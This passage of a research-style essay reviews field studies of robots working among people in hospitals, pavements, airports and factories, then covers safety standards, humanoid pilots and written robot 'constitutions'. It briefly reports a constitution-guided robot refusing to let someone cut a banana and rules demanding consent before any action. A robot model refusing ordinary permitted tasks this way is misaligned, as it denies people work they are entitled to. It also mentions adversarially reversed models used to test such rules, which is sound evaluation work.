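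Mutlu and Forlizzi attributed the difference to patients' needs, which shaped how each unit worked. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It also kept breaking down in their busy, cluttered corridors.

*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) describes a hospital robot that transported linen at fixed hours and needed somebody to load its tray. On the cancer ward, staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, so sometimes nobody was there to load the robot and the job stalled. The post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who didn't transport patients and so was always there to load it.

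The hospital study came close to a direct test of whether norms are local, because both wards had the same robot and the same employer. But the wards differed in workload as well as custom, and some of the trouble arose because nobody was free. A designer who had read the study could also have given the robot a separate timetable for each ward. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that good behaviour is local than that nobody could write it down.

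Later hospital projects had similar results. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) concludes that findings from one hospital transfer directly to another only if the workflow and resources are comparable. The hospital group MultiCare gave up its 14 Moxi robots, which were supposed to help nurses. According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, the maker's own count is nearly 100 Moxis still at work in more than 25 other hospital facilities, but a robot can stay in a building without being much use. Georgadarellis et al. (2026) concluded that robots on nursing units are currently best suited to background jobs.

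### The work of fitting a robot in

Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, shadowed and interviewed service staff who worked with or around mobile robots at three Danish hospitals. She found unrealistic expectations and, in places, more work for the staff, although hospitals buy robots to save staff time. She recommended making clear who is responsible for the robots and providing dedicated support staff.

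Her thesis draws on the sociological concept of *articulation work*, the work of making other work fit together. With a delivery robot, this might include moving a trolley out of its way, finding out why it has stopped in the lift, and telling the next shift, none of which would be recorded in a count of completed deliveries.

The thesis also draws on research into non-use, which looks at people who could use a technology but don't. Non-use is easy to misread, since a robot left idle because nobody wants it will offend very few people, and a manager who counted complaints might think it was fitting in well.

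The extra work can help some employees and harm others. *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018) describes Barrett and colleagues' study of robots in two British hospital pharmacies. Technicians expanded their role by looking after the robot. Pharmacy assistants lost control over their own tasks, which increasingly depended on what the robot and the technicians needed.

### A buggy, a bin and a delivery robot

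Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied the Starship robots that deliver food along pavements in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Two of them followed and filmed robots on three days between August 2022 and March 2023, collecting about six hours of video. For some journeys they ordered the food themselves. Like Suchman in her photocopier study, they analysed short stretches of film closely and didn't count how often things happened.

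In one encounter, a robot was driving along a pavement towards a person pushing a buggy.

| The robot | The person with the buggy |
|---|---|
| It turned towards the middle of the pavement to get round a bin with rubbish bags beside it. | They steered close to the shop fronts, which left it room to pass. |
| It cleared the bin but kept driving towards the shop fronts. | They pulled in even closer, then had to stop. |
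| It straightened up, drove on and steered slightly left. | They waited, and blew out their cheeks. |
| It moved clear. | They started pushing again. |

People in this region generally let someone with a buggy go first where space is tight. The person had also moved over early to offer the robot room, which most pedestrians would have noticed and used. Reeves and colleagues interpret the blown-out cheeks as exasperation, and as a sign that the person thought the ordinary norm still applied. One gesture is weak evidence, but their interpretation will probably seem plausible to anyone who has pushed a buggy through a town centre.

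The pedestrian was delayed, but the robot hit nothing and never had to wait, so an engineer who recorded only collisions and delivery times would have seen the encounter as a success.

Other people in the videos made similar adjustments with less fuss. Three people walking together towards a robot on a wide pavement curved around it. Sociologists had observed decades earlier that people expect a lone walker to go round a group, so the robot should have gone round them. On a narrower pavement, a pair moved into single file well before the robot reached them, then squeezed past a post along the edge of the kerb. A pedestrian walking behind a robot had to stop abruptly when it braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground.

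Pedestrians interpret a stop as a signal. At the entrance to a shopping centre, a pedestrian stopped to let a robot through. The robot then braked hard, just after another pedestrian had crossed its path. The waiting pedestrian hesitated, took the robot's stop as an offer to go first, and stepped forward. The robot then started moving again, into their path.

Reeves and colleagues argue that "collaboration" is a misleading word for how pedestrians and robots share the street, because people make most of the adjustments. They prefer to say that people accommodate robots. Pedestrians predict where the robot will go, leave it room, and time their own movements around its abrupt ones, so that the two seem to take turns. From a distance this looks like cooperation, since nobody collides and everyone gets where they are going.

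The researchers chose these clips because they showed people and robots close together, so the clips don't show how often a robot gets in somebody's way. People mostly took no obvious notice of the robots. The researchers couldn't tell when a remote operator might have taken over, so a person may have caused some of the clumsy driving.

A designer could also write the rule "give way to buggies where the pavement is narrow" in a few words. It is harder for a moving robot to recognise that someone has pulled over to offer it room to pass.

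### What an airport floor is for

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two robot cleaning systems mopping the floors of a large European airport. They found that the robots failed to take into account where people were heading, who was with whom, and what people use different parts of the floor for. Passengers know that people queue in front of a counter and work behind it, but a cleaning robot may treat both areas much the same.

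They also discuss what they call the halting problem, which earlier research had found with self-driving cars. A machine stops for no obvious reason, and the person facing it stops too. Neither the person nor any onlooker can tell whether the machine is giving way or stuck. If it starts moving just as the person does, both may have to stop again.

Brown and colleagues looked for this kind of trouble to learn what moving among people requires, so their videos don't provide a failure rate for the robots. They point out that a robot may avoid collisions well enough and still not fit in. Engineers have made some progress on this, and programs can now estimate which pedestrians are walking together from how far apart they are and which way they face. That would help with the three people in Milton Keynes or Northampton, but not with a counter.

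The human cleaners at the airport swept under benches, where the robots couldn't go. They also sometimes recleaned areas a robot had already cleaned.

### Hidden helpers in Seoul

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours in two weeks with delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They walked beside the robots, interviewed operators and people at 15 businesses, and had more than 30 shorter conversations with people who regularly shared the street with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers.

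The robots played a message asking people to let them pass, and people routinely did. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". People who saw the robots occasionally tended to find them cute, while those who shared the streets with them daily were more likely to find them admirable.

Human operators did much of the work out of sight. They wore ordinary clothes and followed the robots with phones and controllers. They drove the robots to their waiting places in the morning and dealt with faults during the day. When a customer came to collect an order, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer was struggling.

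The robots also made more work for shops. A delivery rider walks in and picks up the food, but a café owner had to carry it outside and load it into the robot. When an order didn't fit, staff had to split it and call a second robot through an app that was separate from the till, whereas a rider with a full box can hang the drinks from the handlebars. If staff were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody phoned.

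*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes less orderly encounters with robots on crowded streets. Pedestrians in a hurry seldom looked down at a knee-high robot, and near-collisions and last-minute swerves were frequent. In one district, people waiting for their own food casually opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants, though they probably would not have opened a courier's bag. So people may give a robot more room than they would give a courier, yet be less careful about what it is carrying.

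### Baxter in a jester hat

*The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) reports on interviews with six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators at three American factories that had owned a Baxter for four to eight months. Baxter is the two-armed model that Tan and colleagues later taught about ownership. The operators worked next to the robot and kept it supplied. Sauppé spent four days at a plastics firm, two at a maker of electrical components and one at a furniture plant.

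The operators described Baxter as a friend or a work partner. One operator sometimes wrote on her time sheet that the robot "was not a team player today", and her colleagues called it her son. At her factory, someone had dressed it in a wig and a jester hat. Maintenance workers and managers, however, called the same model monotonous and error-prone. Sauppé and Mutlu think that the early demonstrations had raised their hopes too high. The robot turned out to be slow and unreliable at sensing its surroundings, so maintenance staff had to make everything around it predictable.

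The operators couldn't always watch Baxter while they did their own work, so they learned to listen to it. Silence could mean that everything had stopped, and one operator compared the robot to a child who has been quiet for too long. The sound of a part landing in the wrong place could mean that another machine had failed. The operators learned what these sounds meant although nobody had written it down, but the robot gained no similar knowledge of the operators.

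Baxter also had a pair of eyes drawn on a screen, which were only for display. Its makers had programmed them to follow the movement of its arms, and a manager said that this helped new employees tell what the robot would do next. This is a small success for explicit rules, because a designer could give people in all three factories a useful signal without knowing anything about those factories. The signal worked in all of them because people almost everywhere look where they are about to reach.

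The operator with the time sheets sometimes suspected that Baxter was beeping on purpose and stopping whenever she turned to look. Garfinkel's students similarly found advice in random answers. Only three operators took part in the study, and most of the liveliest remarks came from this one, so other people who work beside robots may be much less attached to them.

All three operators wished that Baxter could make conversation. People at neighbouring workstations chat to pass the time, and an operator with a robot at the next station has no one there to chat with.

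### More talk around fewer workers

Workers at a Danish manufacturer with over 2,000 employees told researchers that they talked more because of the robots. For *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022), Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues interviewed six operators a total of 14 times between February and May 2021 and visited the factory two or three times a week. The firm had replaced a production line about 60 metres long with a compact cell containing two robot arms. Four people had worked on the line in each shift, compared with three in the cell, and the firm planned to reduce the cell's staff to two.

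On the old line, each worker could talk easily only to the nearest one or two colleagues. In the cell, everyone stood within a few metres of each other, and the arms kept working while people paused. The operators said they talked, laughed and helped each other more. They also cared more about whom they worked with. When a manager moved one woman's chosen partner to the night shift, she went to see him about it and picked somebody else.

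Other employees also began to meet around the robots. Office workers came over to watch the arms and ask about them. Their office was on the same floor as the robots, behind a glass wall, but the operators spoke of "going up" to it and complained that supervisors seldom came "down".

Knowledge about the robots spread unevenly. Nobody had given the operators formal training, and the outside technicians mostly worked during the day. The night shift had to rely on what the day shift remembered to mention at the changeover, so two operators from the later shifts temporarily moved to days to learn more. One experienced operator had trouble explaining how to run the robots and let newcomers learn by trying. Within months of the firm buying the two robots, its employees had developed tacit knowledge about running them, even though the machines run on explicit programs.

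Cheon and colleagues arrived during the change, so their comparison with the old line relies on the operators' memories. The firm was growing and nobody was losing a job, which probably improved the mood. The robots were also new, and people may talk about them less once they are used to them.

Other robots have had the opposite effect. The same paper cites research from the 1980s in which workers socialised less because monitoring a factory robot took so much concentration. It also cites a study in which surgical robots moved the surgeon away from the patient and the rest of the team. A robot's effect on how people interact may depend more on where it makes them stand and how much attention it needs than on whether it has any social skills.

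*Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, by Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), reports on Snackbot, a robot meant to be sociable, which delivered snacks at a workplace over four months. A custom formed around it that nobody could have written down beforehand. As Cheon and colleagues describe it, employees who used to eat a snack alone in their offices began gathering around the robot with their coworkers, and they learned from each other how to respond to it.

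### Who rescues a stuck robot

When delivery robots first appeared in Tallinn, passers-by freed some that had got stuck in the snow. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Dobrosovestnova and others that attributed the help partly to the robots' cute appearance. In Seoul, an operator was assigned to rescue the robots and tried not to be noticed. In the Danish factory, an outside technician rescued them during the day, but the evening shift had to manage alone after he went home.

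Designers could reasonably plan for any of these arrangements, but they would need to know which one to expect. The Tallinn rescues also happened early on, and strangers may lose interest in digging out the same company's robots every winter, much as coworkers become less patient with a newcomer.

### Whose tacit knowledge?

If people adapt to robots this readily, robots may not need to learn many unwritten norms, because people can supply the tacit knowledge instead. Pedestrians already live with buses and street-sweeping machines that don't follow pedestrians' unwritten norms. A robot that stops before it hits anyone, asks to pass and moves predictably might manage with a short list of rules, because a new custom such as "let the robot through" makes many of the old ones unnecessary. The field studies support this view. The robots in Seoul and England delivered food, and Baxter's operators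 learned to work with a machine that understood nothing about them.

The same observations also support the opposite conclusion, because the people who stepped aside were using knowledge that the robots lacked. They recognised early that the robot would not move, worked out who was walking with whom, and found a gap. If everyone on the pavement had been as limited as the robot, they would have kept stopping to avoid each other. The studies therefore give some idea of how much unwritten knowledge people need to share a space, and show that when a robot lacks this knowledge, the people around it may have to compensate.

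Those people also lose time. In an invented example, a delivery by robot saves a courier 20 minutes, takes 3 minutes of a café worker's time, and delays 150 passers-by by two seconds each, or 5 minutes in total. People save 12 minutes overall, but the delivery company gets the benefit of the 20 minutes, and the café worker and the passers-by get nothing for the 8 they lose. If an operator also has to follow the robot for 20 minutes, there is no overall saving.

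Two seconds may also be a poor measure of the burden of giving way, since stepping onto a kerb is easy for some people and impossible for others. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the two researchers who filmed had a physical disability or impaired sight or hearing, and they call for studies that pay more attention to people with these disabilities.

The second conclusion seems stronger for a robot in a workplace. A pedestrian gives way to a robot once, but a mechanic would have to make room for the same one every morning. The hospital's medical staff had this kind of repeated contact, and they resisted.

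These studies cover only a few sites, and most of the robots in them did not have current AI models. TUG's failure to recognise a bad moment and a Starship robot's failure to make way for a buggy in 2022 or 2023 therefore don't show what a newer robot could do. A vision-language model might well recognise that the person with the buggy should go first, but it would have to do so quickly enough to steer the robot, and the simulated tests suggest that models don't always act on norms they can recognise. None of these studies followed the humanoid robots that companies are now trying out in factories. Their findings about people may stay relevant for longer, since people will probably keep making room for machines that get in their way.

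This willingness makes it harder to test whether a robot has learned a shop's customs. If the mechanics in the repair shop stop correcting their robot after a month, the robot may have learned to leave unfinished jobs alone, or the mechanics may have started carrying every half-finished gearbox into a room that the robot can't enter. The supervisor could find out by laying eleven old parts in a row on bench 3 and asking the robot to clear the bench.

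## Workplaces and rulebooks that make the norms explicit

A supervisor could have the mechanics carry every half-finished gearbox into a room that the robot can't enter, so that the robot no longer needs to recognise one. Engineers often change a workplace until a machine has very little left to infer, and this is probably the strongest reply to the view that robots have to learn unwritten norms. An engineer can accept that the existing norms are unstated, local and even impossible to list in full, because the shop replaces them with a smaller set of written norms and the people do most of the adapting.

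### Tape, outlines and tags

Many factories already mark their floors and tools as part of *5S*, a method of workplace organisation from Japanese manufacturing. The name refers to five Japanese words, usually translated as sort, set in order, shine, standardise and sustain. In the repair shop, a team might go about it like this:

1. They put a red tag on anything that nobody seems to use, and remove it if nobody claims it by a set date.
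2. They give everything else a marked place. Each shared tool hangs over its own painted outline, so a bare outline shows which tool is missing.
3. They clean the shop, which makes leaks and stray parts easier to spot.
4. They use the same colours and labels at every bench and on both shifts.
5. They inspect the shop regularly to check that people are keeping this up.

People developed 5S for other people, but it would also have prevented all four of the robot's offences.

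| The custom | How the shop could mark it | What the robot has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unfinished jobs alone. | Mechanics put them in yellow trays. | Is the object in a yellow tray? |
| Keep the floor clear for engines. | Painted lines run from the door to bench 3. | Is the spot between the lines? |
| Don't take a mechanic's own wrench. | Every shared tool has an electronic tag. | Does the wrench have a tag? |
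| Don't put things on a taken chair. | The robot never puts anything on a chair. | Is this a chair? |

The chair rule is much broader than the custom, since most chairs are free most of the time. But the robot loses very little by never using chairs, and it no longer has to judge whether a jacket on a chair means the seat is taken. Designers can often avoid difficult judgments like this by making a rule broader than necessary.

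The rest can go into the task model as ordinary preconditions. The robot may pick up an object $x$ if

$$\mathrm{tagged}(x) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{inYellowTray}(x).$$

The supervisor's rule about Petra's pliers kept getting longer because the robot had to decide whether she was still using them. Now Petra, who knows the answer, makes that judgment and tells the robot by putting the pliers in a tray.

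Marked places also help a robot guess who owns things. In a shop where people left tools wherever they last used them, the odds that a wrench on Omar's bench was his were only 5 to 4. If the mechanics started putting tools back so reliably that his bench held 98% of his wrenches and 2% of Petra's, the odds would be 49 to 1.

A factory can go further and assign the robot its own station. If nobody else works or keeps tools there, questions about borrowing hardly arise.

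### What the safety standards cover

Robots already have detailed written rules for one kind of norm, not hurting people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Part 1 of the current edition covers emergency stops, speed limits, stopping distances, warning signs and the instruction handbook, among much else (ISO, 2025). It also covers three ways for a robot to work near people. A person can guide the robot by hand, it can slow down or stop as someone approaches, or its power and force can be low enough that a collision won't cause injury.

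ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added detail for robots that share a space with people, and ISO moved much of it into Part 2 of the 2025 standard. It includes limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. It also has a formula for the smallest safe distance between a moving robot and a person:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person could walk before the robot stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ allows for an arm reaching into the area before the sensors register it, and the two $Z$ terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

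Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.2 while braking evenly. With 0.2 metres for the other three terms, it has to begin responding when the person is 1.3 metres away. If it moves at a quarter of the speed and can brake in 0.1 seconds, about 0.56 metres is enough.

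This norm is unusually easy to write down because it depends on distances and speeds. The robot doesn't need to know who the person is or why they are approaching. It could obey the formula and still scatter the gearbox, since ISO 10218 is about injuries and has no rules on who owns which tools. The standard is good evidence that a committee can write some norms for every factory in the world, but weak evidence that it could do the same for customs about workbenches.

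Committees are also slow to revise standards. The ISO 10218 revision took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). That may be acceptable for limits on force, since the force that bruises an arm doesn't change, but the mechanics might rearrange their benches twice in a month.

An ordinary robot arm on a heavy base stays upright when somebody cuts the power, but a humanoid robot that has to keep balancing may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. IEEE (2025) pointed out that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, and its committee was still reviewing a draft in June 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO plans a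 second part on how to fit such robots into a particular job, where most workplace-specific questions would come up.

### Humanoid robots at fixed stations

In November 2026, Volvo Cars had humanoid robots on the floor of its factory in Ghent, Belgium. The robots, called AEON and made by the Swedish company Hexagon, have arms and a head but move on wheels. Potter reports in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* that their first job is to place components in two fixtures, frames that hold parts in position, which they learn to do by imitating a demonstration. They will handle several parts and move around the production area later, once they have passed each earlier step. Volvo plans a wider pilot in the first half of 2027 and aims to have the robots doing real production work by the middle of that year, so there is no evidence from Ghent yet of how they get on with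 colleagues.

BMW has chosen a similarly cautious approach for its factory in Leipzig. The Star's *Carmaker BMW to trial humanoid robots at German factory* (2026) reports that the two AEONs there can move components in a space that has already been fully scanned and digitised. Hexagon expects battery assembly to move from BMW's "Innovation Garage" into the factory in a later phase, according to its *New milestone with BMW Group*. The car-parts maker Schaeffler plans to use 1,000 AEONs. They will train and pass tests in a separate industrial hall in Germany before they go near a live production line, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon's AEON Humanoid Enters Schaeffler's Dedicated Training Gym*.

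ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of car wheel bearings, has 15 Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics loading and unloading parts at 15 workstations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could steadily hold rings with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

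At that speed a robot makes nearly a hundred attempts an hour, so a 98% success rate would still mean about two failures an hour at each station, and a person may have to sort out some of them. The figure also measures only whether the robot loaded the part, not whether it got in anyone's way. Even in this workshop, with one robot per station, people walking past disrupted the robots' performance, as did oil stains and changing light. The robots needed data from the production line itself to cope.

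These robots succeed partly because the companies using them control so much of the setting. ZhaoFeng's robots load a limited range of parts at known stations, and Volvo's fill two fixtures. Companies with a lot of money at stake keep organising the workplace around the robot, which supports the case for doing so. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested the same robots in a less orderly workshop and recorded the number of complaints.

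Preparing a factory for a humanoid is also somewhat at odds with the reason for buying one. Volvo's head of manufacturing, Magnus Nilsson, said that AEON's design lets it "fit into our production as it is today". If a factory has to scan, mark and rearrange everything first, an ordinary robot arm might do the job faster. City News Service gives about 10 seconds a cycle for fixed arms and says that humanoids make more sense for smaller firms that often switch products, but those firms would also have to keep moving the tape.

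### A constitution for a robot

A program can check for a yellow tray without understanding ordinary language. A robot whose planner is a vision-language model can also receive rules in plain English, and Google DeepMind has experimented with collecting these into a *constitution*, a list of rules that the model reads before every decision. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write most of the rules:

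1. The researchers started with an ordinary picture of a home or office.
2. One model suggested something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another model edited the picture.
3. A model described jobs that a robot might be doing in that scene, with good and bad instructions for each.
4. It then wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

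The researchers merged thousands of such rules into shorter lists. They then had a model repeatedly invent a case where a rule failed and amend the rule to cover it, much as the supervisor kept amending the rule about taking tools from benches. After ten rounds, the rules tended to be general and wordy.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They scored the model by how often it agreed with people. They also ran the test with a model told to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly.

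| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Model told that good is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' best reported result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. Most of the improvement comes from the model with reversed values. With a normal model, 128 rules raised agreement by only about four percentage points, and two short rules did slightly better. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

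Long, specific rules seem to matter most when nobody can rely on the model's judgment. "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a well-meaning model and a malicious one, but "do what a good person would do" does not. A shop might need only a couple of sentences about sensible mechanics if it trusts its robot's judgment, but it has a good reason to want the long list if it worries about somebody tampering with the robot.

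Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that robots need common sense to interpret one. One of the generated constitutions instructs the robot to respect other people's property, which doesn't help if the robot has classified the wrench on the mat as shared. It also requires the robot to obtain consent before performing any action, and a robot that took this literally would ask before sweeping the floor. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items.

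A robot can also understand a rule but misjudge the scene. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", then showed them a picture and asked them to point to things they could safely handle. Depending on the model, they broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. To obey it, they had to estimate from the picture how heavy an object was, or whether it would twist out of the gripper.

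Scores on similar tests have since risen substantially. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for planning a robot's work. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the company's figures.

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Test on people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
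| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new version of the ASIMOV benchmark that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

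Still, 93.0% is too low for avoiding collisions with people. Utomo also notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second, and a person can walk 1.6 metres in that time. Google DeepMind forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare (*Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). A sensible designer would therefore let the model deal with chairs and wrenches but leave the emergency stop to separate sensors and a simple program.

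### Testing a rule, and investigating afterwards

Suppose a robot could learn the customs of the repair shop just by watching. The supervisor might still prefer written rules, because they are much easier to test. If the shop has five kinds of marked area and four kinds of tag, there are only twenty combinations, and somebody could try them all in a morning. A learned norm has no such list of cases. If a robot behaves well in $n$ randomly chosen tests, the supervisor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly

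$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a robot offends less than once in a thousand occasions would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the robot then learned something new, the supervisor would have to repeat the tests.

The twenty tests show that the robot obeys the markings, but not that the markings cover everything the mechanics care about. The robot might pass every test and still drain a bucket of oil that somebody was saving.

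RoboTIPS, a British research project, set out to build an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to help investigators find out why something went wrong. *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, by Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, describes a box that records what the robot did, how its software reached each decision and what was happening around it. The researchers also wanted people to be able to ask the robot "why did you just do that?" and get a simple answer. They planned to stage accidents and hold mock investigations with witnesses, because they didn't think anybody should accept the robot's account without checking it.

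Such a record is most useful alongside a written rule. If the log shows that the robot detected a yellow tray and took the part anyway, the fault is in the software. If it shows no yellow tray, the investigator can ask who forgot to use one. If the robot had only a learned estimate that the move was 12% likely to annoy someone, it is harder to tell whether anyone made a mistake.

But Webb and colleagues, building on Suchman's work, argue that guidelines, like plans, are open to interpretation and cannot produce safe behaviour by themselves. They wanted the black box because they expected things to go wrong in ways no guideline had anticipated. They also expected recordings to differ even when researchers set up identical situations, because people would react to the robot differently each time.

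Written rules can also make it easier for workers to object to what a robot does. If a posted rule lets the robot take any tool with a tag, Petra can object at the next meeting and ask to have the tag removed from her torque wrench. She can't easily object to a pattern stored in a neural network. But the best-scoring constitution has almost 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and no mechanic will read that much before approving it. Mechanics could find it easier to challenge short, readable rules that a robot learns on site and shows them for approval than a long constitution that it arrives with.

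### Customs a robot should not copy

Some unwritten norms are unfair. An apprentice may end up cleaning everyone's bench, or the only woman in the shop may always have to order lunch, though nobody decided this. A robot that learned by watching would treat these customs like any other, and might bring the apprentice every dirty tray.

A robot can also create an unfair custom by learning from complaints. In the earlier formula, the robot gains 10 points for clearing some parts and loses 50 times the probability that people will condemn it. Suppose Omar complains 40% of the time when the robot moves his things, and the apprentice, who is new and nervous, complains 5% of the time. If the robot uses complaints to estimate condemnation, moving Omar's parts scores −10 and moving the apprentice's scores 7.5. The robot will leave Omar alone and keep disturbing the person least able to object. A rule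 that protects everybody's yellow tray equally avoids this.

Supervisors can also write unfair rules, and a painted line around the best bench might just reflect who had the most influence when it was painted. A written rule has the advantage that people can see it, but that helps only if the apprentice feels able to complain about the line, which is doubtful if he was too nervous to complain about the robot.

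A robot that learns by watching staff also collects information about them. The record that helps it work out who owns each tool would also show how long Omar spent away from his bench on Tuesday afternoon. According to Utomo, Google requires its customers to notify identifiable people near a robot that uses these models and get their consent, and asks for face blurring. But employees may find it hard to refuse their employer's request.

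A marked workplace reduces the need for this but does not remove it. The separation formula uses a person's position, not their identity. Electronic tags are more intrusive, since a cabinet that records who took each wrench also records who was working. The shop could choose tags that identify only the tool. It could also let the robot keep a norm it has learned and delete the footage it learned from, though the mechanics would have to trust that someone had deleted it.

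### When the tape is wrong

Markings go out of date. Suppose the repair shop has 40 of them, and each has a 2% chance every month of becoming wrong because a bench has moved or a tag has fallen off. After six months without an inspection,

$$40 \times (1 - 0.98^6) \approx 4.6$$

of them will be wrong. A mechanic who sees tape round an empty patch of floor will guess that something used to stand there. A robot that trusts the tape will keep driving around it, which is harmless, but it will also trust a shared tag that somebody has stuck on the wrong wrench. The fifth step of 5S exists because people don't keep these things up on their own, and the robot gives them another reason to, at the price of more work.

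People also adapt to the rules in unintended ways. Once the mechanics notice that the robot never touches a yellow tray, some of them will probably start keeping their sandwiches in one. Before long, half the clutter in the shop could be in yellow trays, where the robot won't clear it. The settlers in the hot-desking office also quietly got round their employer's policy.

Hospitals and homes are harder to mark than factories. ISO's standard for industrial robots excludes healthcare robots, household products, and service robots in places open to the public. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the rules may also need to differ, since robots in a factory might need to freeze whenever people are around, while robots in a hospital may need to keep working close to people. In the cluttered corridors of the wards that resisted TUG, beds would probably soon have blocked a painted lane.

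Few families would accept floor tape and tool outlines in their living room. But they might not need them if a robot can remember what people tell it, as in LUDIUS, where nobody had to label the guest towel.
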